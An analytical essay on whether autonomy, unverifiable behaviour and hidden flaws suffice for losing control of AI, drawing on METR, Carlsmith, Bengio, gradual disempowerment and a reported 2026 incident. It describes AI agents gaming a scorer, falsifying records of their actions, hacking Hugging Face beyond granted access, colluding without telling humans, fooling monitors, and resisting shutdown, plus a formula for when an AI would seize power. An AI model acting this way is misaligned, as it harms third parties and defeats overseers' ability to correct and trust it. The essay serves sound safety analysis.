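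Barak relies mostly on an impression of current models, supported by an argument that they are able to scheme. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with a chain of reasoning whose summary ran to 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan. Barak does not define bounded misalignment precisely or try to prove that it is the main kind of misalignment.

The arithmetic assumes that monitors fail independently, but they can fail together without colluding. Three copies of one model would tend to overlook the same bug. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that agents can also go wrong together. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways, which fits Barak's description. But more than half of the 1,000 or so agents joined the attack and none told a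 human, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that when one copy becomes misaligned in a particular situation, others are likely to follow, even if none has a lasting secret goal.

Those agents were not acting as monitors, so the incident does not directly refute Barak. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says it is unknown whether the same model, set to watch the attack, would have reported it or helped to hide it. A model that optimises only for its own score should report what it sees, because reporting earns a monitor a good score. But a model trained to cooperate with other agents might learn to cover for them. The obvious remedy is to use monitors that differ from the agents they watch, which would also reduce shared blind spots.

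The more fundamental objection is that bounded misalignment may not last. Barak concedes that scheming could emerge as models become more capable ("we certainly cannot rule this out"). The monitors might then share the agent's agenda, in which case adding more of them would be useless. Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming while they are still bad at it. This would work if models start to scheme clumsily and improve with practice, but not if a model became highly capable before it acquired a reason to scheme, because there would be no clumsy stage to catch. Barak expects careful monitoring to reveal any change, which assumes that scheming starts out clumsy.

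AI monitors may also be expensive. Barak wrote in a 2025 essay that safety may require more computing power for monitoring than for the work itself. A utility that pays for this has higher costs than one that doesn't, so utilities face competitive pressure to drop AI monitors as well as human approval.

### Whether misalignment grows or shrinks

Barak treats the use of AI to develop AI as a special case, because each system's faults can affect the next. *AI 2027* describes a chain of separate agents. Barak replaces the chain with a continuous process, Agent(t), whose level of misalignment changes over time according to some differential equation. Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, because a rate of change of exactly zero would be a remarkable coincidence.

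Barak gives no equation, but suppose each generation has *r* times the misalignment of the one before. After twenty generations, about 12% of the original misalignment would be left if *r* were 0.9, but it would have grown nearly sevenfold if *r* were 1.1. Developers would therefore not need to align the first system perfectly, as long as each system was slightly better aligned than its predecessor. Barak is optimistic that they can achieve this through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, but adds that it "remains to be seen".

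There is a gap in the claim that misalignment must grow or shrink. Suppose each round of training adds a fixed amount of new misalignment, *a*, while correction removes a fraction, *b*, of whatever is there. Then

dm/dt = a − b × m

and misalignment settles at *a*/*b* and stays there. No coincidence is needed, because the level returns to *a*/*b* whenever something disturbs it. A steady level might be tolerable in a chatbot but not in a system that runs the grid, so developers could lose ground even while misalignment held still, simply by giving the same kind of system more important work.

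Barak also notes that representing misalignment with a single number is a simplification, since it has several dimensions. Developers correct the misbehaviour they can see, so visible misalignment could shrink with every generation while hidden misalignment grew, and their measurements would show steady progress. Barak's model is therefore much more reassuring if people can measure hidden misalignment, but assuming they can is close to assuming that the evaluation premise is false.

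There is little evidence yet on whether misalignment grows or shrinks as models become more capable. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath after the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was slowing its training efforts because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". It had paused training of one model for two weeks and put a larger run on hold. Greater capability had not made the problem go away, but Altman gave no comparison with earlier models, so his account doesn't show whether misalignment was growing. In the optimists' favour, the company noticed the problem before release and slowed down.

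### Proving that a system meets a specification

Testers can try only some of the situations that a system will meet, so a system that passes every test may still have serious flaws. A mathematical proof can cover every situation. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues set out a general scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

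For the grid, the specification might be that no transmission line ever carries more than its rated current, and the world model would include the equations for how power flows through the grid. The verifier would have to show that the agent's settings keep every line within its limit in every state the model allows. It could check each proposed setting without explaining the agent's neural network, and a simpler controller could take over whenever the proof failed. The neural network might still contain a bug or a backdoor, but neither could overload a line. The hidden-flaw premise requires a fault that could cause serious harm, so it would be false if the specification covered every serious harm.

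Software is the most promising place to start, because people define the rules it runs by. Barak calls formal verification of complex, widely used programs a "holy grail" that AI could help to reach. Barak says software has so many bugs partly because developers would rather add features than fix them. Donald Knuth stopped adding features to the typesetting program TeX in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since, and TeX is now nearly free of them. If AI makes coding almost free, developers will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. AI systems can also write computer-checked proofs of difficult mathematics, which makes the verifier look like the most achievable of the three parts.

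Safety is much harder to guarantee in the physical world. A proof applies only to the world model, so if the model leaves out a tree growing towards a power line, the line can fail even though the proof is valid. The specification is a worse problem. Engineers can write "no line exceeds its rated current" in symbols, but not "do not hurt anyone". For that, they would have to decide how long a power cut may last for a patient on a home ventilator, and make similar decisions for every other way electricity affects people. Bengio and colleagues say that it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong formally without listing every possible case. They compare this to writing laws without loopholes when people with something to gain will work hard to find them. A capable agent could search for loopholes faster than people could close them.

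Barak also wants AI systems to follow detailed specifications, but not purely formal ones. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak says nobody has an automatic way to find edge cases and contradictions in a specification. Where the rules don't settle a case, Barak wants an AI system to do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable, which is a sensible standard but hard to express in a theorem.

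Supporters of proof can reply that a narrower guarantee is still useful. One that covered only line currents would rule out one of the ways an agent could burn out a line. They can also replace certainty with a bound on risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and others, looks for the most cautious theories that are still plausible given the data and uses them to bound the probability that an action breaks the specification. The Scientist AI guardrail adds uncertainty about what the specification means, so a change can be blocked if it is dangerous on any plausible reading. Both methods still depend on having roughly the right theory among the candidates. If no candidate includes the tree, the estimated risk will be too low.

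This may be manageable for the grid, since engineers have good equations and long experience of how networks fail. Nobody has anything similar for an agent that can send emails, spend money and write software for other companies to use. Proof therefore works best for systems with a narrow job and few permissions, which are also the systems that Narayanan and Kapoor's restrictions would make safest.

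## The case that the list of conditions is wrong

Critics can dispute both that the three conditions are sufficient for loss of control and that all three are necessary. A flawed, autonomous AI system whose behaviour can't be verified may fail in a way that people easily recover from, and people may lose control of AI systems that have no flaws.

### What the three conditions leave out

Automated trading can meet all three conditions without anyone losing control for long. The programs place orders without a human approving each one, nobody can judge an order in the milliseconds before it goes through, and some programs contain faults that testing missed. Occasionally the programs push each other into a flash crash. In the United States, circuit breakers halt trading when prices fall too fast, which gives people time to work out what happened. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher,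 2026) recommends similar measures for some AI accidents. Circuit breakers work in markets partly because trading programs don't resist a halt.

On Bengio and colleagues' account, loss of control requires three factors, and the trading programs lack two of them. An AI system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The capabilities include deceiving people, recognising a test, carrying out long plans despite obstacles, and copying itself to new machines. A system would have to combine several of these over a long period. The propensity could come from misalignment or somebody's instructions. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI system can reach, and what it is permitted to do. The grid agent with the clock-change bug works in a critical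 environment but has no propensity to undermine control.

This list overlaps only partly with the three premises. The autonomy premise corresponds to permissions, and the hidden-flaw premise corresponds to propensity when misalignment is the cause. Bengio and colleagues discuss human oversight but don't count it as one of their factors. Capability partly covers the unverifiable-behaviour premise, since a system that is good at deception is also hard to evaluate.

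METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides the evidence similarly in its *Progress Report* (2026), roughly into means, motive and opportunity. It asks what agents inside AI companies can do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether an attempt could succeed despite monitoring and other safeguards. METR also separates three stages of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission: starting one, hiding a large one during an investigation, and keeping it going while the company tries to shut it down. It judged that agents in early 2026 could plausibly start a small one but not do the other two. The three premises do not distinguish these stages. An undetected flaw in an unsupervised agent might be enough to start a rogue deployment without being enough for it to survive discovery.

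The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a narrower question in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, namely what has to be true before an AI system would try to seize power. Carlsmith gives three groups of prerequisites:

- **Agency:** the system acts on plans, sticks to them long enough to carry them out, and understands the world well enough to see how it could gain power.
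- **Motivation:** it cares at least a little about the results of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.
- **Incentives:** all things considered, going rogue looks better to the system than its best alternative.

Carlsmith presents the incentives in a diagram, but they also fit into a formula. Let *p* be the system's chance of success, *W* the value it places on success, *F* the value it places on failure, *C* its aversion to the steps it would have to take, and *B* the value of its best well-behaved option. It has reason to go rogue if

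p × W + (1 − p) × F − C > B

Suppose the grid agent secretly wants power. It values going rogue successfully at 100, failing at 0 and continuing its ordinary work at 60, and has an aversion of 10 to the steps that going rogue requires. It would go rogue only if its chance of success were above 70%. If better server security cut that chance from 80% to 60%, the agent would keep working, although it would be just as misaligned, autonomous and hard to evaluate as before. It would also keep working at an 80% chance of success if training raised the value of its ordinary work to 75. Carlsmith calls the first approach option control and the second motivation control, and thinks that researchers focus too much on extreme versions of each. Societies, for example, prevent theft both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

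This is a more serious challenge to sufficiency than the trading example because it assumes the worst kind of flaw. An AI system could have a hidden wish for power and still never act on it. The classic arguments for takeover avoid this problem by assuming a superintelligence that can win easily in many ways. In that case *p* is close to 1, and *C* is close to 0 because the system can choose a route it has few objections to. It then needs only to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative. Carlsmith finds such an advantage "disturbingly plausible" if AI improves very fast, but not obvious, because slightly weaker AI systems would already be helping with security and oversight.

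Carlsmith expects the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, to hold by default, but thinks the case for the incentives prerequisite is much less clear. The incentives could also change. An agent that behaves well because misbehaviour would probably fail has a reason to misbehave once its chances improve. Carlsmith thinks it will be hard to avoid a situation where people stay in charge only because AI systems choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed.

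### When recovery fails

An AI system that escapes control also has to outlast the response. Gruetzemacher divides that response into containment and neutralisation, followed by recovery. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Neutralisation removes the threat before people restore those services. That could be hard if the system resists, for example by splitting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) among thousands of household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system when people relax their precautions.

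A widespread shutdown of power and networks to contain an AI system could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so governments might hesitate to order one. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society to survive a shutdown, which would make the threat of one more credible. In Carlsmith's terms, a more credible threat lowers *p* for an AI system considering a takeover.

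Recovery depends on the surroundings as much as on the AI system. A country whose power stations have physical shutdown switches that no software can bypass might recover from a rogue agent, though only after extreme damage, while a country without such switches might be unable to recover from the same agent. Recovery also depends on timing, and Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

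| List | Autonomy premise | Evaluation premise | Hidden-flaw premise | What the three premises leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues: capability, propensity, deployment environment | Permissions, which are part of the environment | Not a separate factor, though deception makes evaluation harder | Propensity, if misalignment causes it | The ability to undermine control; access to critical systems |
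| METR: means, motive, opportunity | Partly covered by what agents can do | Monitoring, which affects whether an attempt succeeds | Whether agents would attempt harm | The skill to cause harm; safeguards other than monitoring |
| Carlsmith: agency, motivation, incentives | Agency, though this concerns planning rather than permission | No direct equivalent, though detection lowers the chance of success | Motivation, if nobody intended it | A good enough reason to go rogue |
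| Gruetzemacher: containment, neutralisation, recovery | No direct equivalent | Detection and verification, which come before the response | The cause of the incident, which may be an adversarial AI system or an accident | Failure to stop the system, remove it or repair the damage |

Gruetzemacher also mentions Whittlestone and Hobbs's (2026) list of misalignment, corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction) and empowerment. It too covers how a system responds to human intervention, which the three premises do not.

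Adding a fourth premise, that recovery fails, would assume much of the argument's conclusion, because the definition of loss of control already includes failed recovery. The same problem arises with the definition in a *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, under which a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. A more useful fourth premise would name conditions that make recovery fail and that people can check beforehand. At the utility, for example, people could check whether the agent could copy itself elsewhere and whether the engineers could still run the grid without it.

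### Losing control of systems that work

Passive loss of control is the main counterexample to the claim that all three conditions are necessary. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) describes a simple version, in which AI systems become much better than people at making decisions. People therefore hand most decisions over to them, as drivers may soon do with steering. AI systems can also use manipulation to take over decisions that nobody gave them. Once they make most decisions, people no longer control the future, and it turns out badly by human standards.

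Only the manipulation requires anything like a flaw. AI Impacts also gives the main objection, that people already own software that far surpasses them at some tasks and it has not disempowered them. This is true, but a driver who uses a route planner still chooses the destination. The objection is much weaker if people let software choose the goals as well.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose that choice without any AI system taking it from them. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they need human labour and thought. They therefore eventually collapse if they fail to meet people's basic needs. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed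 at around 60% for more than a century. People can buy coffee because others earn a living producing it, and they can afford it mostly because they do useful work themselves.

If AI systems replace human labour, most of the money employers spend on wages stops going to workers. Strikes lose their force when an employer can run more copies of an AI system instead. A state that raises its revenue by taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies can spend some of their profits on influencing both the state and public opinion. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to return to human labour.

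People may become richer through share ownership or a basic income while their influence over the economy shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

Every AI system in this story could do exactly what its owner wanted, so the hidden-flaw premise can be false. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. The evaluation premise could also be false, if each company can tell that its own AI system is doing a good job. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast and complex for close oversight, so the story is a weaker counterexample to that premise. The autonomy premise is harder to remove, because people who examined and genuinely decided on every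 action would not have handed over control, though people who merely signed off on each one might have.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Testing one model at a time would therefore miss much of the problem. Much of the prevention the paper proposes comes later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still support themselves.

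Some forms of gradual disempowerment do not count as loss of control under the definition used here. If only a few shareholders direct the AI systems, most people have lost their influence, but the systems are still under human control. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that power could become concentrated among a few people, but argue that a great deal of it could also pass to the AI systems.

People might also resist long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, describe the feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it. They show a society drifting towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have often organised to change how their societies use a technology. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that pressure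 in one area weakens resistance in another, as when companies use economic power to change the law. Both could be right at different times, because workers who can still bring an economy to a halt are much better placed to resist than people whose labour nobody needs. A defender who relies on that resistance has to assume it comes early enough.

Jedlička does not expect resistance to make the transition calm, and thinks that fear of advanced AI, or hope for it, could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak describes a similar family of scenarios, called "hot mess". In these scenarios several problems combine, much as they did before the First World War, and no single event explains the result.

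Barak's example begins with job losses that turn the public against AI. Data centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in a damaging attack, and the US government restricts all new models to national security and AI companies' own research. Rumours spread about what those models can do, partly because one or two have acted in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

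Barak is optimistic overall, but guesses that if the transition to artificial general intelligence goes badly, it will end in a hot mess. Some models in the example are misaligned, but no hidden flaw in any one AI system explains the war. But it is a weaker counterexample than gradual disempowerment, because a war that human leaders choose to start is a catastrophe but not a loss of control over AI, unless, for example, autonomous weapons keep fighting and nobody can stop them.

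The scenario does matter to people who hope to prevent one of the conditions from being met. Barak warns that a measure against one danger can increase another. In the scenario, the restriction on new models helps push AI development into secrecy.

### When people see the harm and do not stop it

An AI system can also escape control while people know what it is doing. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyse this possibility with methods from safety engineering. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller keeps a process within safe limits by sending commands and receiving feedback. Analysts use STPA, the accompanying hazard analysis, to look for commands that are missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or applied for too long or too briefly.

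At the utility, the engineers are the controller, and the process includes both the AI agent and the grid. Control can break down in four places:

- **The controller:** the engineers may have inadequate safety rules, react too slowly, or misunderstand what the agent can do or is trying to achieve. They may also know that they should intervene and decide not to.
- **The command:** an order to stop may arrive late or not at all. An agent might also tamper with the login system so that it treats the engineers as impostors.
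- **The feedback:** the engineers may receive reports that are late, incomplete or false, perhaps because the agent has altered them.
- **The controlled process:** the agent may receive a valid order and ignore it, either because it has other goals or because it weighs the intended goals differently.

The evaluation premise covers the feedback and the engineers' understanding of the agent, and the hidden-flaw premise covers much of what can go wrong in the process. Neither premise covers a command that fails or a decision not to give a command.

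Barrett and colleagues attribute such decisions mainly to dependency. Suppose the utility's engineers discover that the agent is falsifying outage records, report it to the board and recommend switching the agent off. The board believes them, but the utility no longer has enough staff to run the grid by hand, and there would be months of blackouts while it hired replacements, so the agent keeps running. The engineers can now evaluate the agent's actions and know about its flaw, but regaining control is still extremely costly.

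Powerful investors may also resist a shutdown, and managers who have staked their reputations on an AI project may refuse to admit that it has failed. An organisation may drop good safeguards after a few years without an accident because it concludes that it never needed them. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STAMP accident model, argues that control often deteriorates in this way before an accident, and that investigators are mistaken to correct only the event that set it off. By that standard, searching for one hidden flaw puts too much emphasis on the trigger.

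Harm can occur even when every part works as intended. For example, a million homes might have AI agents that charge the homes' batteries whenever electricity is cheap. Each agent makes a sensible choice, but if they all start charging in the same second, they could overload the grid. Gruetzemacher describes a related case in which AI systems compete for energy or money so quickly that they exhaust the supply before people can intervene.

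In their control-loop analysis, Barrett and colleagues study in detail only a simple arrangement, in which human controllers oversee an AI system already in operation. They leave interactions between several AI agents, recursive self-improvement and cases without a single controller for later work, so the analysis does not cover the home batteries or gradual disempowerment in any detail. They also use "loss of control" for any departure from safe limits, which includes many accidents that people could quickly reverse. The analysis identifies ways control can fail but does not estimate how likely each one is to cause a catastrophe.

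### What the defender can say

Defenders of the argument could count all these problems as flaws by taking "the system" to include the institutions around the AI. An economy that no longer needs people would then have a serious flaw, and so would a utility that depends too heavily on a dangerous agent to switch it off. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at UK AISI, gives this view some support because it treats safety as a property of whole systems.

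Nearly every organisation has social failures, so if they count as flaws, the premise is true almost everywhere and no longer helps to distinguish dangerous AI systems from safe ones. Testers could not find such a flaw by examining a model, and developers could not remove it by proving that the model meets its specification. Many of these failures are not hidden either. The utility's board, for example, knows that the utility has too few engineers. The defender would therefore have to drop the word "hidden" too, leaving the claim that people lose control only when something has gone wrong.

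A better reply is to restrict the argument to active loss of control. Bengio and colleagues apply their three factors only to the active form, and discuss part of the passive form under risks to human autonomy. Gradual disempowerment is then no longer a counterexample. The hidden-flaw premise also fits much better, because the usual active scenario involves an AI system with a goal that nobody intended.

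There would still be exceptions, such as the case in the control-loop analysis of an AI system that refuses an order because it correctly sees that obeying would be dangerous. If the grid agent blocked a shutdown for that reason, it would be resisting its operators while pursuing the goal they gave it. A defender could call the refusal itself a flaw, but that again stretches the word's meaning. The evaluation premise also has an exception, because an AI system with an overwhelming advantage over humanity could take control even if people could tell that its actions were harmful.

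Even with the restriction, the three conditions are not sufficient for loss of control. A flawed AI system must also be able to resist control, have a reason to do so, and survive attempts to stop it.

The restricted argument also excludes passive loss of control, so preventing one of its conditions would no longer be a complete defence. Passive and active loss of control are connected in practice. Gruetzemacher rates adversarial incidents partly by how deeply the AI system is embedded in infrastructure, because this makes containment harder. A utility that has spent fifteen years coming to depend on a well-behaved agent will find that agent harder to remove if an update gives it a harmful goal.

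## How much autonomy AI systems are given

A utility that lets an AI agent deploy its own changes to the grid software assumes that the agent can do the work alone, that nobody needs to approve each change, and that engineers can withdraw the permission if something goes wrong. The autonomy premise concerns only the permission to act without approval, but how much that permission matters depends on the agent's ability and on whether people can revoke it. An agent that gets stuck every ten minutes gives people plenty of chances to step in, and an agent that people can switch off at once is much less dangerous than one they can't. Researchers have measured ability for years, but permission is harder to measure, and much of the evidence about withdrawing it comes from accidents.

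### How long a task an agent can finish alone

The usual measure of ability is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes humans when the agent is expected to succeed at it half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

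METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours. The agent would then be 80% reliable on four-hour tasks, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. A grid operator would care most about the last figure. METR doesn't report it, because an accurate measurement would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

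By May 2026 the best models were close to the limit of METR's test, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart had shown horizons doubling every four months, and the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

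An evaluation of one new model points the same way. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. (Anthropic had the chance to edit that summary before METR signed it off.)

The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that two tenfold increases in the horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30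 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### From test tasks to real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's test tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, in figures OpenAI released two months later, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

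Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data of this kind discredits forecasts built on benchmarks. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores how long a task agents can complete with 80% reliability. The result is 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. These ratios imply that the actual limit is roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

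An agent can have an 80% horizon of minutes and still finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. An agent can't do some short jobs at a company because it lacks a password or background knowledge, while some long jobs are routine, so success falls only slowly as tasks get longer. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible, which would lower the 80% figure however good the agent was. Still, other evidence supports the general point. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

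Naam's figures support the expectation that people will stay involved, because owners have good reason to keep approving an unreliable agent's work. The figures are less reassuring about harm. An agent too unreliable for a utility, which needs it to be right nearly every time, could still get around a restriction, because that takes only one success. A company may run a thousand agents at the same time, and if each had an independent 1% chance of getting around the restriction, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

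### What people let agents do

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. People therefore now approve projects rather than individual commands. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on computing for their agents, according to Udinmwen. That pays for more actions than anyone could review carefully one by one.

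Usage figures don't show exactly how often people let agents act without approval, since a researcher with five sessions open might approve every command or none. But the volume of activity limits how much checking is possible. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find out whether its models had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one transcript a minute without stopping would need more than 900 years to read them all.

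So the premise is plainly true of agents' small actions inside AI companies. Whether it is true of consequential actions depends on which actions count as consequential. Releasing a model is one, and a person still makes that decision. Agents are left to run commands in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed off from other systems, because the commands seem harmless there. But those commands can be consequential if the sandbox isn't actually closed, and several sandboxes in 2026 weren't.

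### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, provides the best evidence on whether companies could withdraw permissions from their own agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer, and shared private information on how the companies used and monitored AI. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. It examines companies rather than individual models, so it includes agents that the public may never see.

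METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power.

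METR drew on this evidence when it concluded, as mentioned earlier, that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. The reassuring second part of that conclusion depends on what agents can't yet do. So does METR's cautious agreement in October with Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models was low.

In an exercise inside Anthropic, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. This suggests that reading a model's written reasoning offers protection for now, because the most advanced models have to reason in writing to do hard tasks. That protection would disappear if models no longer had to reason in writing, or if nobody read what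 they wrote.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR regards as an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they had other kinds of influence. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. They could also remove or anonymise private information, and METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. These pressures all favour the companies, though they aren't a reason to think the main finding is wrong.

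METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its November measurements of time horizons and of Mythos 5.2 provide evidence about the agents' capabilities, but much less about whether a company could find and stop them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to turn a security weakness into a working attack and prove it by retrieving a hidden code, or "flag". Each agent worked in its own sandbox. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

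One agent concluded that its task had no legitimate solution. On 8 July it used shared internal software to set up a message board that other agents could reach, and more than 50 of them posted within a few hours. They soon had a general method for working out the flags without carrying out the attacks. They also wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify any agent that had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. They tried to interfere with the scorer and to falsify records of their own actions. About 1,200 agents used the board in all.

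The attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of this project. One agent found credentials for the site and a way to extract files from it, and about 700 agents joined in. The goal that appeared most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools.

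The autonomy premise held, but the agents had been given only part of the access they used. OpenAI had let them run commands without approval inside their sandboxes. Nobody had given them permission to access Hugging Face, and they got in by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Capable agents can use a narrow permission to gain broad access, so an owner who wants to keep the premise false has to consider everything an agent could reach, including through unknown vulnerabilities.

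The hidden-flaw premise held at least in part, because testing had not revealed that the agents would attack another company for a score, although they were already known to cheat. There had also been warnings. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists unexpected communication between agents in May, and then a compromise of the same shared software, which caused an outage in early July.

The evaluation premise was probably false, because people could understand the agents' behaviour well once they looked. The transcripts were mostly readable, and Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Nobody at OpenAI acted on the evidence in time to prevent the attack, but somebody probably could have.

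Hugging Face itself detected the attack. It announced the breach on 16 July, nine days after the start of the period the investigators studied, and the programmer Simon Willison notes that it still did not know which model was responsible. By then, warning signs had been accumulating for about two months, since the first unsanctioned messages in May. On 19 July, according to Axios, OpenAI's agents identified another vulnerability, this time in a machine underlying their own test environment.

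The damage stayed limited for several reasons. The agents were trying to get a good score and had no apparent use for lasting control of Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it explored what it could do. Hugging Face also responded competently. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how the company reconstructed about 17,600 logged events, closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the activity. These measures worked, but the agents were not trying to survive them.

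METR's finding from the spring mostly still holds. OpenAI had started these agents, so they were not a rogue deployment in the ordinary sense, and they did not withstand an active investigation. But around 1,200 agents coordinated for days before anyone stopped them, which is much more than "small". The evidence also has gaps. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the copy of their report's opening on beSpacific, and their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the extent of the security compromise from the investigation. They could not question the model that did most of the damage.

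### Claude on real websites

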